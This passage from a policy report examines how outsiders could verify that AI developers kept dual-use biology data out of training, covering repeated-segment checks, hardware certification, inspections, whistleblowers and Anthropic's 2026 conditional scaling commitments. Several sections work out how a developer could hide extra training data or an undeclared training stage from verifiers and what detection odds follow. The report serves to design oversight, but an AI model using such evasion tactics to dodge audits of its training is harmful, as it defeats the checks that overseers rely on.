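| Interpolation | Smooths over the jump with invented checkpoints that blend two real ones | No overfitting to the declared data at the invented checkpoints |
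| Subtraction | Declares data it did not use | Too few sampled documents with the expected jump in M |
| Addition | Uses data it does not declare | An unusually large change in the weights, then a mismatch when the verifier repeated the segment |

Detecting subtraction, where a developer declares data it didn't train on, is useful when the developer exaggerates how much training it did, for instance on data meant to make the model safer. The test could detect when 5 percent of a segment's declared data was missing, except in the smallest model. But only hidden additions matter for a promise to exclude dangerous data, because declaring harmless documents that were never used doesn't break that promise.

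The overfitting test can't detect added data, because the verifier has no copy of the hidden documents to test. The verifier has to notice that the weights moved too far, or happen to repeat the right segment of training. A developer can keep the weights from moving too far by leaving out as much declared data as it adds, so that the total amount of training stays the same. If it swaps only a little data, the test for missing data probably won't detect the swap either.

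### How small a hidden addition can be

The smallest addition that Choi and colleagues tried on GPT-2 was computer code equal to 5 percent of one segment, or about 25 million tokens, which is 0.3 percent of the whole run. On the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, they added one thirty-second of a segment. Repeating the segment exposed the added data in both cases. The researchers didn't look for the point at which detection fails, but they say the method would miss a modest amount of data in a few segments.

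In a frontier training run, the same percentages represent far more text. If a run of 10 trillion tokens were also divided into 18 segments, 5 percent of one segment would be about 28 billion tokens. O'Brien and colleagues used only about 300 million tokens of biology papers to restore part of the knowledge that their filter had removed from much smaller models. A verifier of a frontier run would therefore need many more checkpoints for a hidden addition to make up a noticeable share of a segment.

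With many short segments, the verifier can repeat only a fraction of them. If a share f of the segments is false and the verifier repeats k segments at random, the chance that it picks at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

| Share of segments that are false | Chance with 100 repeated | Chance with 300 repeated | Repetitions needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | about 300 |
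| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | about 30,000 |

These chances assume that repeating a false segment always exposes it. In the last row, one segment in 10,000 is false. If the run has exactly 10,000 segments, a checker who repeats 300 of them redoes 3 percent of the training and has a 3 percent chance of finding the false one. Random checks will usually catch a developer that cheats throughout a run but will probably miss one that cheats briefly. Brief cheating may be enough if a small data set can teach a dangerous skill, and Maiwald and colleagues needed very little extra training to undo the filtering of their protein models.

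A developer that wants to hide 300 million tokens in a 10-trillion-token run with 10,000 segments has to decide how widely to spread them. In a single segment, they would make up 30 percent of the data, and the weights would probably move suspiciously far. Spread over the whole run, they would make up 0.003 percent of each segment, less than a thousandth of the share that Choi and colleagues tested on GPT-2. Ten segments with 3 percent each might be a good compromise. If the verifier then chose 300 segments at random to repeat, it would have a 26 percent chance of including at least one of the ten. In the five-developer example, that would deter a patient company, for which a yearly chance of one in nine was enough, but not a company that plays only once.

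### Chips that give slightly different results

Even honestly repeating a training run doesn't reproduce a checkpoint exactly. Processors round numbers, and different chips add them in different orders, so small discrepancies build up over many steps. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that a repeated run whose hash differs from the original's therefore proves nothing. A verifier has to allow some mismatch, and a developer can try to cheat within that allowance.

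Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, reduced the allowance by comparing gradients, the adjustments that training would make to each parameter next, instead of the weights themselves. They measured how much honest repetitions differed across ten types of processor and, to allow a safety margin, set the limit at three times that. Then they simulated a developer that knew the limit and pushed a language model towards chosen wrong answers as hard as it could without exceeding it. They tried the same attack against other methods, with 100 target answers for a model of 4 billion parameters:

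| Check | Wrong answers that the attacker achieved |
|---|---|
| None | 86% |
| Overfitting test alone | 86% |
| Distance between weights, every step | 0% |
| Distance between weights, every 400 steps | 31% |
| Distance between weights, every 2,000 steps | 100% |
| Gradients, at any interval up to 2,000 steps | 0% |

The second row is a little unfair to Choi and colleagues, who never meant the overfitting test to be used alone. The results for distance between weights are more worrying, because Choi and colleagues' protocol relies on such distances and their GPT-2 segments were 1,000 steps long. Comparing gradients looks like a clear improvement. When auditors repeated 5 percent of the intervals, it added 14.3 percent to the computation needed for training. But Su and colleagues only fine-tuned models, which means training existing models further, and their main tests changed about 25 million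 parameters. They also tested an attack aimed at specific answers, which may be easier or harder to detect than extra virology papers in the training data.

More sensitive tests can produce false alarms, and these accumulate just as detections do. If each honest segment has a 0.1 percent chance of failing, an audit of 300 honest segments has a 26 percent chance of flagging at least one. Choi and colleagues recommend repeating a suspicious segment several times, which should clear most honest developers before anyone accuses them.

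*PoTS* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) checks every training step instead of a sample. The auditor follows the training and recalculates only the model's last layers at each step, which takes about a third as long as the step itself. In models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, this revealed hidden instructions to misbehave when at least 10 percent of a batch contained them. A third of the cost of a frontier run is far too much for a routine audit, and 10 percent is a large share of a batch. The looser method in *SciCheck* (2026) checks whether a run's saved snapshots look like those of a genuine run and spot-checks some segments. That should help detect invented runs, but a real run with a little extra data will also look genuine.

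### Data that arise during training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. The developer can't hash this data in advance because it doesn't exist yet, and Choi and colleagues say their protocol doesn't apply to it. They allow for data that arrives in large batches, since the developer can calculate a new seed for each batch before training on it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests another partial solution, in which the verifier confirms that the developer didn't generate the data in a way that would help it cheat.

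The developer could also save everything the model wrote, so that the verifier could regenerate a sample of it from the nearest checkpoint. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that a verifier can reproduce a model's output exactly on NVIDIA chips without slowing the original computation. The developer has to avoid one type of operation and record details such as the software version, the number of requests processed together and how it divided the work among processors. The method covers running a model, not training it, but it would help to show that the declared model wrote its own training data. Web pages that the model looked up during training would still need a separate search.

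### Learning from an unfiltered model

Synthetic data, text that another AI model wrote, can carry excluded knowledge into a new model. If an unfiltered model writes an explanation of how to alter a virus, a search of the training set has a fair chance of finding it. Distillation is harder to check. In one common form, the developer trains the new model to match the probabilities that an existing model, the teacher, assigns to every possible next word. Those probabilities reflect what the teacher has learned, including anything it learned from dual-use data. The new model's training record could therefore be accurate and contain only harmless documents even if the teacher trained on excluded material.

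It is unclear how much dangerous knowledge would pass through a teacher model's probabilities on harmless text. Ordinary microbiology papers would probably transmit more than cookery recipes. But an agreement that didn't cover teacher models would leave an easy way around it, especially for a company that already owns an unfiltered model. The training record should therefore list every model that supplied text, probabilities or scores, and each of those models should have its own record. At first, companies would have to give up many of their best existing models as teachers or show that little excluded knowledge gets through. The rule on starting weights already covers a related shortcut, since a developer can't start with an unfiltered model's weights and claim a random start.

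### Showing the record without giving it away

Choi and colleagues assume that the verifier can see the data, weights and code and will keep them secret. No frontier developer is likely to give a rival that access. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an earlier paper by Shavit, describes a way to verify without it. The developer first hands over only hashes of its training record. Later it loads the record itself into a computing cluster that both sides trust. Software there confirms that the record matches the hashes, runs the tests and reports whether they succeeded, so the verifier never sees the raw data.

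The cluster needs many suitable chips because it must be able to repeat a segment of a frontier run. To reduce the number required, Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer repeat a chosen segment on its own machines and save checkpoints at closer intervals. The verifier would then apply the same tests to the shorter segments, dividing them again if necessary, until one was short enough for the verifier to repeat.

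### Looking for traces in the finished model

Membership inference uses a model's behaviour to estimate whether a particular document was in its training data. It needs no training record, so it would be convenient for a verifier if it worked well. Researchers often score a method by the chance that it ranks a document from the training set above one from outside the set. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

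*CheckMIABench* (2026) tested several such methods on Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and none scored significantly above 0.5. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, had more success with a method that trains many comparison models. It worked on models of up to 1 billion parameters but scored below 0.7 in practical settings. Training dozens of comparison models at frontier scale would cost far more than the audit it was meant to replace. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) also explains that larger models train on more data with fewer passes through it, so each document leaves a weaker trace.

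Testing many documents together is more promising. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that identifies probable training documents while keeping the share of wrong identifications below a chosen limit. The method needs comparison documents that were definitely not in the model's training data, which are hard to find for published virology papers. When used to check exclusion, membership inference can at best show that a company used known documents. A negative result is weak evidence that the company excluded the data, because it could have used other documents or paraphrases of the known ones.

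However, a verifier with access to checkpoints could combine the two approaches by running the overfitting test on its own list of forbidden papers. If the model had trained on them in one segment, their scores should jump together at the next checkpoint. Suppose 60 percent of them show a bigger jump than the median for similar unseen papers, when chance would give 50 percent. With 100 papers, the excess is about two standard errors, which is suggestive. With 1,000, it is more than six, which would be very hard to attribute to chance. Choi and colleagues didn't test this, and it would work only if the list contained the papers the developer had used. But it would address the weakest part of their protocol with little extra work.

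### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a proof of training, the developer publishes a cryptographic commitment to its data and weights, much like a hash, and proves that the declared procedure produced the weights from the data. The verifier would see no secrets, and because the proof covers every training step, the developer could not hide a few papers in an unchecked segment. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit that adds a second stage, in which auditors request the result of any calculation on the committed data and weights, which could include a search for excluded material.

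The obstacle is the amount of computation these proofs require. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system, Kaizen, takes 882 seconds to prove a single training step of an image model with 10 million parameters. At that speed, proving the 18,000 steps of the GPT-2 run would take about six months, and GPT-2 has twelve times as many parameters as the image model. The paper says that proving full training takes a prohibitive amount of computation for the kind of model now used for language.

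Their own system instead proves how well a committed model scores on sequences that an auditor chooses afterwards. By adding up measurements of the main components, they estimate that it takes 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for 13 billion. An auditor could use this to confirm a low score on a weapons exam without seeing the weights. But the proof doesn't show what data the model was trained on, and a developer can train a capable model to score badly.

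### How far the methods are from frontier scale

None of these methods has a published demonstration on a frontier training run. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, from April 2026, calls statistical comparison of repeated runs and certification by hardware promising but says they "do not yet exist at the scale of frontier training runs". Su and colleagues, also in a 2026 paper, tested their gradient comparison on nothing larger than the fine-tuning of a 4-billion-parameter model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also says that researchers have done only limited experiments on proofs of training data.

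Hardware certification may be the best long-term prospect, because it avoids both the sampling problem and the computation that cryptographic proofs require. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes a prototype from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, and the startup Mithril Security. It uses a security chip found in most servers to record hashes of the software, training code and data, and to bind them to the resulting weights in a certificate. A verifier who had searched a data set could then confirm that a model was trained on that data set, with nothing added. The prototype handles only fine-tuning on public data, and no outsider had audited it when the paper was written. The verifier also has to trust the chip, which a state might be able to tamper with. Even a perfect certificate covers only the training that a developer declares, so it can't rule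 out a second run on other machines.

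## Detecting undeclared training in data centres

A developer could hand over a complete and accurate record of a clean training run, then copy the weights to other machines and train the copy on the excluded data. The record would still be accurate, but the developer would be using a different model. To rule this out, a verifier has to know what the developer's other chips were doing. Researchers have proposed several ways to find out, mostly for agreements between rival states. These methods might expose a secret pretraining run, but most would miss a short extra stage on excluded data, because it takes so little computing. It may be more practical to check that the model a developer offers to the public is the one in the record.

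### How little computing an extra stage needs

Training on a token takes about the same amount of compute whether the token comes early or late. The compute for an extra stage, as a share of pretraining compute, is therefore roughly the number of extra tokens divided by the number of pretraining tokens.

Suppose a company pretrains a model on 10 trillion tokens, using 10²⁶ operations. Shavit puts the peak speed of NVIDIA's H100, a common AI chip, at 10¹⁵ operations per second. Training runs commonly reach about half the theoretical peak, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND and four co-authors. At that rate, the figures are as follows:

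| Stage | Tokens | Share of pretraining | H100 chip-days | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 10 trillion | 100% | 2.3 million | $110 million |
| Extra stage, high estimate | 30 billion | 0.3% | 7,000 | $330,000 |
| Extra stage, low estimate | 300 million | 0.003% | 70 | $3,300 |

The low estimate is the amount of biology text that O'Brien and colleagues used to retrain their small filtered models. A frontier model might need more, so the high estimate allows for a hundred times as much. The high estimate is also close to the 0.4 percent that Maiwald and colleagues needed, at most, to undo the filtering of their largest protein model. The company would need enough chips to hold the model in memory, but not for long. A thousand H100s would finish the training in a week at the high estimate and in under two hours at the low one.

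### Snapshots from the chips

Shavit's 2023 proposal starts with the chips' firmware, the low-level software built into them, which would interrupt work at random moments and copy whatever part of a model's weights was in memory. The developer would keep the copy, and the chip would store a hash of it for an inspector to find. Because the timing would be random, the owner couldn't swap in innocent weights just beforehand.

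Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips, either in the data centre or at a neutral site. They would confirm each serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes. For every hash, the developer would have to supply the matching weights and a training record that explains them. The verifier would test the record by repeating parts of the training. If a hash came from a hidden stage of training, the developer would have to admit to the excluded data or invent a false record. Governments would also track chips from the factory onwards so that nobody could secretly stockpile them. Shavit considered this feasible because fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips that were advanced enough in 2023.

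The scheme works well for large training runs. If a company owns 100,000 H100s and each chip takes a snapshot about every ten days, 60 inspections a year give a 90 percent chance of catching a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations. Shavit also estimates that about 232 inspectors could find runs of 10²⁵ operations anywhere, fewer than the 280 inspectors that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021.

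Catching a smaller run, the size of GPT-3, would take 24,300 inspections a year at the same company. A run that size is about as large as the high estimate for an extra stage. By the same formula, catching the low estimate would take about 2.5 million inspections, or 25 of every chip each year. Shavit acknowledges that the framework doesn't cover small-scale training or the fine-tuning of existing models. It would also miss older chips without the necessary security features. Some AI chips would have to be exempt, because they are also useful for work such as climate modelling, which is hard to distinguish from training using firmware.

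### Six layers of verification

In 2025, Baker and colleagues described six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance by itself. Their scope is computing that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. They say a rule about 90 percent of a frontier model's training data would fall within that scope, but a rule about 100 percent might not, because a company could break it with a small amount of computing. A promise to exclude all dual-use data might fall outside the scope for the same reason, since it covers all of the training data.

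| Layer | What it observes | What it could reveal about training data | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features on the chip | The chip's own code and data | Which data produced which weights | Basic versions are on sale, but robust ones may require new chips |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Pieces of the data, or activity that doesn't fit the declared run | Needs new devices and methods of analysis |
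| Analog sensors | Power use, temperature, electromagnetic signals | Nothing about its content, only whether declared work explains the computing used | Needs better ways to interpret the readings |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees choose to report | Any forbidden data or hidden run they know about | Ready to set up |
| Staff interviews | Answers, and contradictions between them | The same, if somebody lets it slip | Simple, with precedents in other fields |
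| National intelligence | Human sources, communications, computer systems | Potentially anything, including hidden data centres | States already do it |

Baker and colleagues conclude that companies and states will probably be able to get around the three technical layers until research advances much further. The three layers that depend on people could give some assurance with little preparation, though nobody knows how much.

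**Network taps.** A tap copies part of the traffic between chips or servers so that a verifier can compare it with the declared work. One tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds or less, so it can keep only a sample. Taps on individual chips would require changes to some of the most advanced and secret hardware in the industry, while taps farther from the chips would capture less of the traffic. Analysts would have to work out from fragments of traffic which program had run, which Baker and colleagues call an unsolved problem. Encryption between chips would also make the copied traffic unreadable unless the developer shared the key.

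A related family of designs, Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEGs), combines taps with tamper-resistant enclosures. Early versions emphasised a lock that would stop a server from doing work that broke the rules. In principle, the lock could block any training job without a registered data set, which would prevent a hidden stage instead of just detecting it. But whoever controlled the locks could also shut down a competitor's data centre, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. Funders granted $4.1 million for FlexHEG research in 2024, which is very little for hardware that would have to resist a determined government.

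An analog sensor, such as a power meter, can show that chips were busy when the developer declared no work for them. It can't read the data, which makes it easier for a secretive company to accept. The verifier estimates how much computing the chips performed and subtracts the declared work. The estimate is hard to make precisely because a chip may use anywhere from less than 1 percent to about 90 percent of its capacity, depending on the task. Throughput can vary even within a well-run training job, as it did by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day when Meta trained its Llama 3 models.

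A 1 percent error over a year's work by 100,000 chips amounts to 365,000 chip-days, more than fifty times the high estimate for an extra stage. Sensors could help rule out a second pretraining run, but they can't establish whether a company kept excluded data out of its models.

Many people work on a frontier model and could report undeclared training. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 credits 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini credits 1,254. In the scheme that Baker and colleagues describe, companies would regularly send relevant employees to an office that the verifier controls. All visits would last equally long, so that their length couldn't reveal a whistleblower. Employees could check the company's declarations about their own work and report anything false, without handing over models, data or code. Rewards may also help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers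 10 to 30 percent of the fines their tips lead to.

An extra training stage needs far fewer people than a whole model. Suppose each person who knows about it has a 5 percent chance of reporting it each year, independently of the others. With 100 such people, the chance that at least one reports it in a given year is over 99 percent. With ten it is 40 percent, and with three it is 14 percent. Even 14 percent would deter the patient company in the five-developer example. But the 5 percent is invented, and a company that meant to cheat would choose people it trusted. Baker and colleagues also expect the number of witnesses to fall as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

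Interviews can reveal information that people would not volunteer, because colleagues who agree on a false story may tell it inconsistently. Interviews work less well on skilled liars, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing better lie detectors because governments and employers could abuse them. Intelligence agencies don't need the developer's cooperation. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies instead of discovering them itself. But other parties may find secret evidence hard to check, and a company can't legally spy on its rivals.

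The layers of detection are largely independent, so combining several mediocre ones can improve the chance of catching a violation. Three layers that each have a 20 percent chance of catching a violation would together catch it 49 percent of the time if their failures were unrelated. The benefit would be smaller for a short extra stage of training, which inspections, taps and sensors would all tend to miss for the same reason.

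### How confidential computing works

The on-chip layer gives the most detailed evidence. Much of it relies on confidential computing, which not only hides data during processing but also certifies which program ran. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, explains the technology for people who work on AI policy. The abbreviation stands for trusted execution environments, a general name for secure enclaves. In outline:

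1. The chip maker builds a unique secret key into each chip.
2. As the machine starts, it calculates a hash of each piece of software before running it, and stores the results in a record that later software can't rewrite unnoticed.
3. The program runs in a protected area. The processor encrypts whatever it sends to outside memory, so the machine's owner sees only scrambled data.
4. The chip signs a report that contains the hashes. A certificate from the chip maker confirms that the signature comes from a genuine chip.
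5. The other party checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of a program it has already reviewed. If they match, it releases its encrypted data to the program.

A verifier could search training data this way, and a developer could run its training code this way to get a certificate like the one Aguirre and Millet's prototype produces.

The reports would be worthless if the chip maker certified a false chip or lost control of its keys, and a hidden design flaw could have the same effect. Owners can also attack the machines physically, with as much time as they like. The security record of such technologies is mixed so far. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who used a laptop in 2020 to break an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Some flaws are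 in the silicon, where software updates can't fix them. Replacing four million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre chips NVIDIA sold in 2023, would cost about $120 billion.

Frontier models are also too large for a single protected area, so many chips have to verify one another and encrypt what they exchange. NVIDIA's H100 has a confidential mode and can set up an encrypted link to the main processor. But *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May 2026 meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, describes current versions of such protection as generally unsuitable for training or running the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

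A harder problem for an exclusion agreement is that a company could train elsewhere without a certificate, or delete an embarrassing one. Baker and colleagues propose that each chip keep a tamper-proof count of its certificates, or slow down unless the verifier confirms receipt. Either measure would require control over the firmware of every relevant chip a company uses, which is much more intrusive than certifying one training run.

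Baker and colleagues also suggest that a developer could encrypt every copy of a model's weights so that only monitored chips could unlock them. They propose this for tracking where a model runs, but it should also help detect undeclared training, because nobody can continue training a model without its weights. The verifier could then concentrate on the chips that have access to the model. The encryption would have to begin during pretraining, since a single unencrypted copy from earlier would be enough to get around it.

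Gloria Z argues that commercial demand will fund much of the necessary technology. Apple, Google, WhatsApp and the startup Tinfoil have already designed AI services around confidential computing to prove that they can't read users' data. This is a good reason to expect better chips and easier certification, but customers who want private conversations have no reason to pay for evidence about what the developer's other chips were doing.

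### Proving which model is running

Much of the discussion at the May 2026 workshop hosted by the research organisations FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety was about the narrower task of proving which version of a model produced an answer. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, this looks feasible with current methods and is commercially useful, because it would also reveal whether an insider had tampered with a model. Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype that signs a model's outputs to tie them to a particular set of weights. By contrast, participants discussed evidence about training, such as proof of how much computing a developer had used, as a direction for future research.

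Several routes to proving which model is running are under development:

- Confidential computing can certify that a server loaded the expected weights.
- A verifier can rerun a sample of requests on the declared model and compare the answers. Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype that deals with the small random differences between runs.
- Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid the need to trust a chip maker. They used to take many orders of magnitude longer than running the model, but researchers have narrowed the gap over the past two years, and the workshop summary calls real-time proofs for frontier models increasingly plausible in the coming years.

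Mauricio Baker outlined an idea in which a verifier would challenge a data centre to prove either what its chips hold in memory or that they have erased that memory. The idea is meant for existing data centres, where fitting new hardware would be slow and expensive.

A company could train a model further after the final checkpoint in its audited record. Verifying which model is running would make this much harder to hide, because any further training changes the weights. If every model that the company offers to the public has to match that checkpoint, the company can't secretly replace it with a copy that has been trained on virology data. For an open-weight model, this check needs no new technology, because anyone can calculate the hash of the published file and compare it with the record. For a closed model, it needs one of the methods above, and the verifier has to check all the company's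 services or a random sample of them.

A secret model that never leaves the company is much less useful to an attacker, although a thief or an employee could still get hold of it. The check also reduces the gain from cheating, because the company can't sell the better model to scientists. The company could still use that model in its own research or as a teacher for later models, so training records would still have to list every teacher. If the developer hid a little excluded data inside the declared run, the published model would still match the record.

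### Rivals under one legal system

Baker and colleagues designed their system for a case in which chip designers, factories, cloud providers and AI companies might all help one government cheat. Two American developers face a much easier problem. If both trust NVIDIA, they can accept its certificates without taking chips apart to look for hidden circuits. They can also rely on a chip's own counters to measure how much work it did, whereas hostile states would need separate sensors. But Google designs its own AI chips and runs its own cloud, so its rivals would probably want an outside check.

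Contracts can provide powers that states would have to negotiate by treaty. The developers could require one another to list all the chips they own or rent, keep logs for a fixed period, and admit an auditor at short notice. They could also exempt reports to the verifier from their employees' confidentiality agreements, since Baker and colleagues list the suppression of whistleblowers among the AI industry's past failings. Courts could order a company to produce documents and pay damages for a breach. If a regulator also enforced the agreement, penalties could be criminal as well as civil. Shavit points out that governments already make companies keep records of financial transactions to prove that they follow the law.

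Employees who change jobs are another source of information. Someone who helped prepare a hidden data set may work for a competitor two years later and have less to fear from the old employer. An evaluator stationed inside the company might also hear about such a project. Neither source is reliable, but a company that wants to cheat has to consider how many people will know and how long they will keep quiet.

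Even under a common legal system, the extra training stage would be hard to detect because it is so small. Financial auditors can compare a developer's computing bills with its declared work, but $330,000 would hardly stand out beside a pretraining run that cost $110 million. A company could also rent chips abroad, where a domestic court would have less reach. Trade secrets are at least as great an obstacle between companies as between states, since direct competitors have the most to gain from one another's training methods. Companies also lose the help of intelligence agencies unless a government decides that the agreement matters to national security.

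Most evidence of a hidden training stage will probably be ambiguous, such as an unexplained block of computing time or an employee's suspicion. Baker and colleagues recommend responding in steps, first by asking for an explanation and then by investigating the people or machines involved more closely. If that fails, the verifier could ask for more intrusive access or, in an extreme case, a temporary shutdown of the suspect data centre. Companies could write these steps into a contract beforehand, with deadlines and a neutral person to settle disputes, so that an honest developer could clear its name before the others abandoned the agreement.

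## Pledges that depend on what rivals do

A company can promise to keep a safeguard whatever its rivals do. It can also make a conditional commitment, which binds it only if named others make or keep the same promise. Neither requires a contract. Anthropic made an unconditional promise in 2023 and replaced it in 2026 with something closer to a conditional one. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since tried to get other companies to match a pledge that Anthropic made alone.

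### What a condition protects against

In the first five-developer example, a company that excludes dual-use data by itself loses 40. If it promises to exclude the data only when the other four do, it loses nothing when they refuse. If all five make this promise and can see what the others are doing before they train, each gains 40. A company that then drops out releases the other four from their promises, so it ends up with zero instead of the 80 it would get if they continued to exclude the data. The condition therefore deters companies from dropping out, as a penalty would, provided that the others notice the breach in time.

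The number of partners a pledge requires also matters. If k companies exclude the data, each of them gets 20k − 60, so four are enough for a gain of 20 each. A company could therefore require only three partners, so that a single holdout couldn't block the agreement. But the holdout would get 80, and all five companies would prefer that position. Requiring all four partners removes this temptation but lets any one company block the agreement.

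If each company's pledge takes effect only after the others have acted, the pledges may never start, because each company waits for the rest. Companies can avoid this by having their pledges take effect as soon as all of them have signed.

### The promise that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in September 2023, contained a promise that did not depend on what other developers did. Version 2.2 (2025) describes it as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. The policy set out AI Safety Levels, with stricter measures for more capable models. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put the next level's measures in place in time.

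Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the general promise to pause. The policy attributes the change to a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

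The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will at least maintain its existing protections for models that could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. It lists classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, access controls, outside testing and security measures, but not data exclusion. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that neither use of their models nor theft of the weights makes a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic expects to meet that standard for known weapons, but makes no such forecast for novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. For those weapons, it promises to extend its existing protections to more uses, identify the most worrying threat pathways, and give policymakers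 recommendations for early detection and response.

An appendix adds three commitments that depend on what competitors do. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, which in practice means models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Whether it would delay a model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
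| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has done so |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |

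Anthropic promises to delay when it has a lead, because delaying would then set it back little. It also promises to delay when all its competitors are careful, because going ahead would then make it the least careful developer. Neither promise applies when a close competitor is careless or Anthropic can't tell how careful that competitor is, although competitive pressure is greatest in those cases. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because rivals pose the same danger anyway, it must publish an analysis of the competition and get approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board.

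The burden of proof also favours going ahead. Anthropic must find clear or strong evidence before either promise takes effect, and it admits that it will often lack the information. A competitor's secrecy is now enough to keep the second promise from taking effect. If companies could verify one another's safeguards, more of these promises would apply.

These promises may already matter. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reported in November 2026 that scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic had not yet published its own conclusion.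 Even if Cotra is right, Anthropic would find it hard to show a clear lead, since OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic would find it even harder to get strong evidence about every competitor's precautions.

The third promise is the most relevant to data exclusion. If a rival excluded dual-use biology data and showed that this greatly reduced the danger, Anthropic would have to make a serious effort to match that reduction. But Anthropic could reply that its classifiers already do so, since the policy compares a rival's safeguard with whatever Anthropic uses instead.

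### Security that one company cannot afford

The protection of model weights shows why Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations. Anthropic's policy refers to a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND. Each security level (SL) on the scale describes the attacker that a developer should probably be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
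|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate, or an insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state's cyber unit on a standard operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | One of the most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

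For SL5, RAND recommends completely isolated networks for training and research, hardware that runs a model without releasing its weights, and physical limits on how much data can leave the building. At a limit of one megabyte per second, for example, a thief would need 23 days to copy a two-terabyte model. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

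Part of the burden of securing model weights is slower research. If isolated networks slow a company's research by 20 percent, it falls about two and a half months behind in a year, which could be its whole lead. If all its competitors accept the same restrictions, their ranking does not change. The public also benefits only to a limited extent when one company secures its weights alone, because a state that wants a frontier model can steal it from whichever company protects it least.

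For models that could help create novel weapons or automate research, Anthropic recommends that the industry reach roughly SL4 on RAND's security scale. It does not promise to reach that level itself, but does promise ambitious research on security. The recommendation seems low for automated research, where Anthropic wants developers to withstand teams backed by top-tier states, because only SL5 is meant to stop such a state when the theft is a priority.

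An agreement could also make security cheaper. According to the policy, developers under a credible industry-wide safety regime would need to protect their model weights only from outsiders, not from one another.

### The case for keeping the old promise

The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that helped build the prototype for certifying training runs, has called on Anthropic to reverse the change. One argument for reversing it is that a promise to pause is most valuable when pausing is expensive. If a company drops the promise as that time approaches, rivals and governments will trust its later promises less.

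The old policy also influenced people outside Anthropic. GovAI says frameworks like it served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. A company that adopts a costly safeguard before anyone else can show legislators that requiring it is workable, and a promise with many conditions does this less well.

Anthropic's account of the incentives is sound, and a promise that a company would break under pressure gives little assurance. But that account justifies only a conditional pause, and version 3.0 states the conditions vaguely. Anthropic could have named the competitors whose restraint it required, specified what evidence it would accept, and let an outsider decide whether the condition was met. Version 3.0 instead leaves Anthropic to judge its own lead and its rivals' safety.

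### Amodei's three steps

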